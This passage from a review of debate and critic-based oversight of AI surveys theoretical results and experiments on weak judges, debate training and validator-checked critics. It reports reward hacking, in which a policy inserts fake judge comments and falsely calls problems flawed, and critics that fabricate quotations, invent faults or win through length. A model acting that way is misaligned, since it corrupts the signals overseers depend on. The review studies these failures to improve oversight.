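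A sound argument would fail in the same way if neither debater could distinguish it from a flawed one. The paper's guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the steps. An honest estimator can still defeat a false argument, stable or not. An earlier version of the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which three of the authors found and fixed.

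These results assume a judge who gets the final small question right. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) constructs learning problems in which the debaters would make only *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but make at least a number proportional to *d* × *k* if the judge gets *k* debates wrong. By contrast, when a learner sees the right answer after every guess, *k* wrong labels add only about *k* mistakes in the long run. The *d* × *k* result is a worst case, but it means that a small error rate in the judge doesn't guarantee a small error rate in the trained model.

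### Five pairs of debaters and judges

Experiments with debate have had mixed results. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, report that in earlier studies, one or two turns of debate between humans did not significantly improve judges' answers to reading questions. Later gains mostly came from tests in which the judge couldn't see the text the debaters quoted. Debate may have helped there by showing the judge the relevant passage, which wouldn't help a judge that has all the evidence but can't follow it.

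*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without withholding any information from the judge. A stronger model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or an abstract visual puzzle and argued for its solution. Another copy of the same model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the baseline, called consultancy, the proposer argued for its solution and nobody replied. The tests used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

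The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. If 70% of solutions are right, a judge that approves them all gets 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 41%. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, how many points debate added to the judge's macro-F1, and how often, in a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge worked through the problem for itself.

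| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone, debater and judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy and debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
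| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

Only the first three gains are statistically significant. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points, because the judge did better under consultancy. The researchers didn't repeat the puzzle experiments with those instructions, so the two largest gains may also depend on the wording.

Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right solutions that they rejected hardly changed. This kind of improvement breaks false ties. When a judge approves both a working program and a broken one, the two get the same reward, and a critic can separate them by naming an input on which the broken one fails.

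Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions, one of which is that the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was about as good as the judge or slightly worse. The debaters in all five pairs were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone isn't enough for debate to help.

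The other condition is that the judge treats the critic's statements as claims to check. In the three successful pairs, the judges nearly always did their own working. In the other two, they did so much less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead. But the two conditions held or failed together in all five pairs, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters.

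Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Adding rebuttals didn't significantly change the scores in the three successful pairs, and 94% to 99% of the individual verdicts stayed the same. So a developer who wants better labels could ask for one independent critique and skip the rest of the debate. On the code problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap, so the gain did not come simply from extra computation.

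In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 after reading the critic was within three points of the critic's own, so a developer could have got about equally accurate labels by using the critic's verdicts directly. The judge is more useful when the developer has reason to distrust the critic, but nobody in this experiment told the critics to mislead or trained them to win.

A critic can also be so much stronger than the judge that the judge can't follow the dispute. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), cited by Elasky and colleagues, Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system, but all four success rates fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

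### People and models as judges

Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 68 people who held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. They judged whether factual claims were true, before and after talking to GPT-4o. In debates, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers. In consultancies, one copy argued for an answer chosen at random, so it was wrong about half the time.

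Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after). After debates, accuracy rose by about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Debate's advantage over consultancy was statistically significant for people with mainstream views (15.2 points) but not for sceptics (4.7 points).

Consultancy did badly partly because the consultant was so often wrong. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge switched 51% of the time. In debates, where one side was always wrong, 12% to 20% of initially correct judges switched, depending on how confident they had been. An opponent therefore seems to protect judges from persuasive arguments for wrong answers. But the comparison exaggerates debate's benefit over ordinary use of a model, because a model that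 chose its own answer would usually be right more than half the time.

Model judges did about as well as people in this study. After debates, they were right 69.8% of the time by default and 78.5% of the time when the researchers gave them human-like personas.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a sharper difference between people and models in a larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Across five experiments, 507 people acted as judges. The researchers chose the judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

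Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028), while consultancy made no significant difference. But these percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people choosing between two statements, and 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing in a group that small. Debate undid much of the harm of the false beliefs but didn't make the judges reliable. In a separate experiment that combined judges' weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

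When the researchers gave the model judges no prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so a critic had less to add and was more able to lead them to a wrong answer. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic has to know more than the judge, but the two studies used different formats. Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a side, so one of them always had to defend a false statement.

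### Resolving a disagreement without a contest

If debaters win by being persuasive, a protocol that lets them change their minds might do better. Lechner and colleagues give some theoretical support for this by constructing problems in which opposing debaters can't learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such a protocol on multiple-choice questions written for experts. They picked questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In each round, the models identified the crux of their disagreement, and each could keep its own answer or adopt the other's. The models stopped when they agreed or after five rounds, and a weaker model then chose the final answer.

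In 10 of 12 conditions, disagreement resolution did better than a debate in which neither model could change its answer, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The conditions combined three sets of questions, two judges and two pairs of strong models.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
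| Always following the stronger of the two models | 64.6% |

Debate did no better here than choosing at random between the two models' answers. Disagreement resolution did much better than random choice, but slightly worse on average than always following the stronger model. It beat the stronger model in one pair (67.6% against 64.9%) and did clearly worse in the other (56.5% against 64.4%). A developer doesn't always know which model is stronger on a given subject, but these results suggest that the protocol often worked by letting the stronger model's answer win.

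The judge had little to do because the strong models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. One of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. If both models settled on the wrong answer, no dispute remained to alert the judge. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. Their method assumes both models are trying to find the truth. With stronger judges, debate was ahead by about three or four points, perhaps because those judges could make use of the disagreement.

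### Training against a critic

The experiments so far used critics to judge finished answers. Critics might help more during training, when the policy can learn to produce answers that the judge overrates.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The training didn't use the correct answers, but the researchers had them, so they could measure what the judge missed.

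In the baseline, the judge read each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of readings in which it accepted the answer. In the debate version, the judge also read a critique, which received a reward of 1 − *r* when the solution received *r*. For example, if six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, its reward was 0.75 and the critique's was 0.25. A single model learned to write both the solutions and the critiques.

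Without a critic, the policy soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It used authoritative language, claimed that problems were flawed, and inserted comments written as if by the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these fake judge comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

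With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as correlated with the truth as before, and the policy's accuracy held up after its peak instead of falling. The peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. Avoiding the later decline is more useful than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

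In another experiment, the judge saw two solutions and chose the better one. The policy exploited this judge faster than it exploited the baseline judge, so the benefit in the main experiment came from the opposing argument rather than from having more text to compare.

### Invented faults

Model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and in computer code (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), as Elasky and colleagues recount. In both studies, the critiques sometimes described problems that didn't exist. The 2022 study also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so critics may not keep up with the models they criticise, even as both improve.

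Rewarding a critic for winning gives it more incentive to invent flaws. When Kenton and colleagues put no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote increasingly long ones and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think that a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it.

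Instructions were no substitute for such rules. The researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, when it behaved the same as a critic told to make the strongest case against every solution.

How well invented faults worked depended on the judge's ability. In another version, the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to sway this judge easily by fabricating quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solution was based on a misreading of the problem. Letting the policy reply to the critique brought the policy's accuracy close to the level it had reached with the normal judge, though replies added nothing when the normal judge was used.

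Debate training had a worse outcome in a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, as described by Kenton and colleagues. The policy again became more accurate, but its critic increasingly won with spurious objections. The starting model could already solve most of the problems, so the critic may have had few real errors to report and won by inventing them. This explanation is speculative because the two studies also differed in their models and methods, but if it is right, critics would be less reliable on excellent answers.

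Discussion can also lead model judges to abandon the right answer. Carro and colleagues formed panels of similar model judges that discussed a question before deciding. Judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority switched to the right one. More diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

### Faults that a program can confirm

A more direct defence is to reward the critic only for faults that turn out to be real. *RLAC* (Wu et al., 2025) does this with an outside check called a validator. The policy writes an answer, the critic names one specific thing that is probably wrong with it, and the validator tests that point. If the fault is real, the critic is scored 1 and the answer is scored 0. Otherwise, the scores are reversed.

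The method starts from the idea that an answer is correct only if it meets every possible criterion. If *R*(*c*) is 1 when the answer meets criterion *c* and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$\prod_{c}R(c)=\min_{c}R(c)$$

The product and the minimum of the criterion scores are both 1 for a faultless answer and 0 for any other. Computing the product means testing every criterion, which is impossible when the answer is a program that has to handle endless different inputs. A single failed criterion is enough to show that the minimum is 0, and the critic's job is to find one.

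The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies, which were checked against Wikipedia. The share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact in every biography reached 86.7% and needed nearly six times as many checks. In programming, the critic proposed test inputs, and the model's average score on a set of benchmarks rose from 55.1% before training to 56.6%. A method that ran 40 times as many tests reached 55.9%. In both tasks, the reduction in checking was much larger than the gain in quality over the method that checked more.

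The critic had to keep learning. When Wu and colleagues stopped training it, the share of its test inputs that exposed a real error fell from 42% to 34% in three rounds, as the policy learned to avoid the faults the critic looked for. The share stayed above 39% when the critic kept learning. In a smaller model's biographies, a frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts than one that kept learning (82.5% against 81.7%), but the policy achieved this by writing less, with 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. Training also depended on the validator's verdicts. When the researchers replaced them with random ones, the trained model did worse than before training.

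New test inputs can also separate programs that tied on the old ones. Wu and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and on an extended version with more tests for each problem. On the original tests, one model scored 83.5% both before and after training with a reward model. On the extended tests, it scored 79.3% before training and 75.6% after. That is a difference of six problems, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

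A program that fails a valid test is wrong, no matter who proposed the test or how persuasively they did so. New tests are therefore safer than arguments, as long as the tests are correct. Critics can also help find faulty tests. Elasky and colleagues read debates about programming problems and found cases in which a benchmark's tests didn't match its instructions, so they built a corrected version of the benchmark.

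### Good answers and excellent ones

In most of these studies, one answer was right and the other wrong. The programs passed or failed their tests, the mathematics had a known result, and the claims about COVID-19 were true or false. None of the experiments asked a judge to rank two correct answers by quality. Wu and colleagues came closest, because a biography can be more or less accurate, but they too counted true and false facts. Elasky and colleagues leave open-ended tasks and rubrics to future work. In 2018, the year debate was proposed, Leike, Krueger and colleagues asked in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* whether its central assumption would hold when statements aren't easy to check.

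Debate was originally meant to rank answers. Bob's answer of Bali shows that the traveller could do better than Alaska, not that Alaska is a mistake. Most later experiments dropped this feature. Kenton and colleagues told the judge to decide only whether the final answer was correct, so a perfect judge would have given a clear proof and a clumsy one the same reward.

Ranking two excellent answers is harder for a critic because it can find shortcomings in both. Replies C and D to the warfarin question both met every criterion. A critic could point out that C doesn't tell the user to keep his father from driving, but it could also find an omission in D, because no reply of reasonable length covers everything. The judge then has to decide which omission matters more, a medical judgement that the critic's argument may influence but can't settle.

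Training could also give small objections too much weight. Kenton and colleagues found that the late-stage critic objected to ambiguous wording, which occasionally won it a few of the eight votes. If seven correct solutions earned a reward of 1 and an eighth earned 0.75 because of such an objection, GRPO would give the eighth an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it were the only wrong answer in the group.

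Wu and colleagues' pass-or-fail reward has a different weakness, because a biography with one error and a biography with five both earn 0 if the critic finds an error in each. The biography with one error still earns more on average, since the critic is more likely to miss one error than all five, but this difference disappears as the critic improves. Two biographies without errors both earn 1, even if one is much more enjoyable to read.

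A developer could test critics on excellent answers by collecting pairs of correct answers and having experts choose the better one without knowing which model wrote it. A judge would then rank each pair twice, once alone and once after reading a critique of both answers. To keep the comparison fair, the unaided judge should get the same amount of computation. The set should also include pairs the experts consider equal. If critiques make the judge agree with the experts more often on the unequal pairs, but also make it pick consistent winners among the equal ones, the critic is finding some real differences and inventing others.
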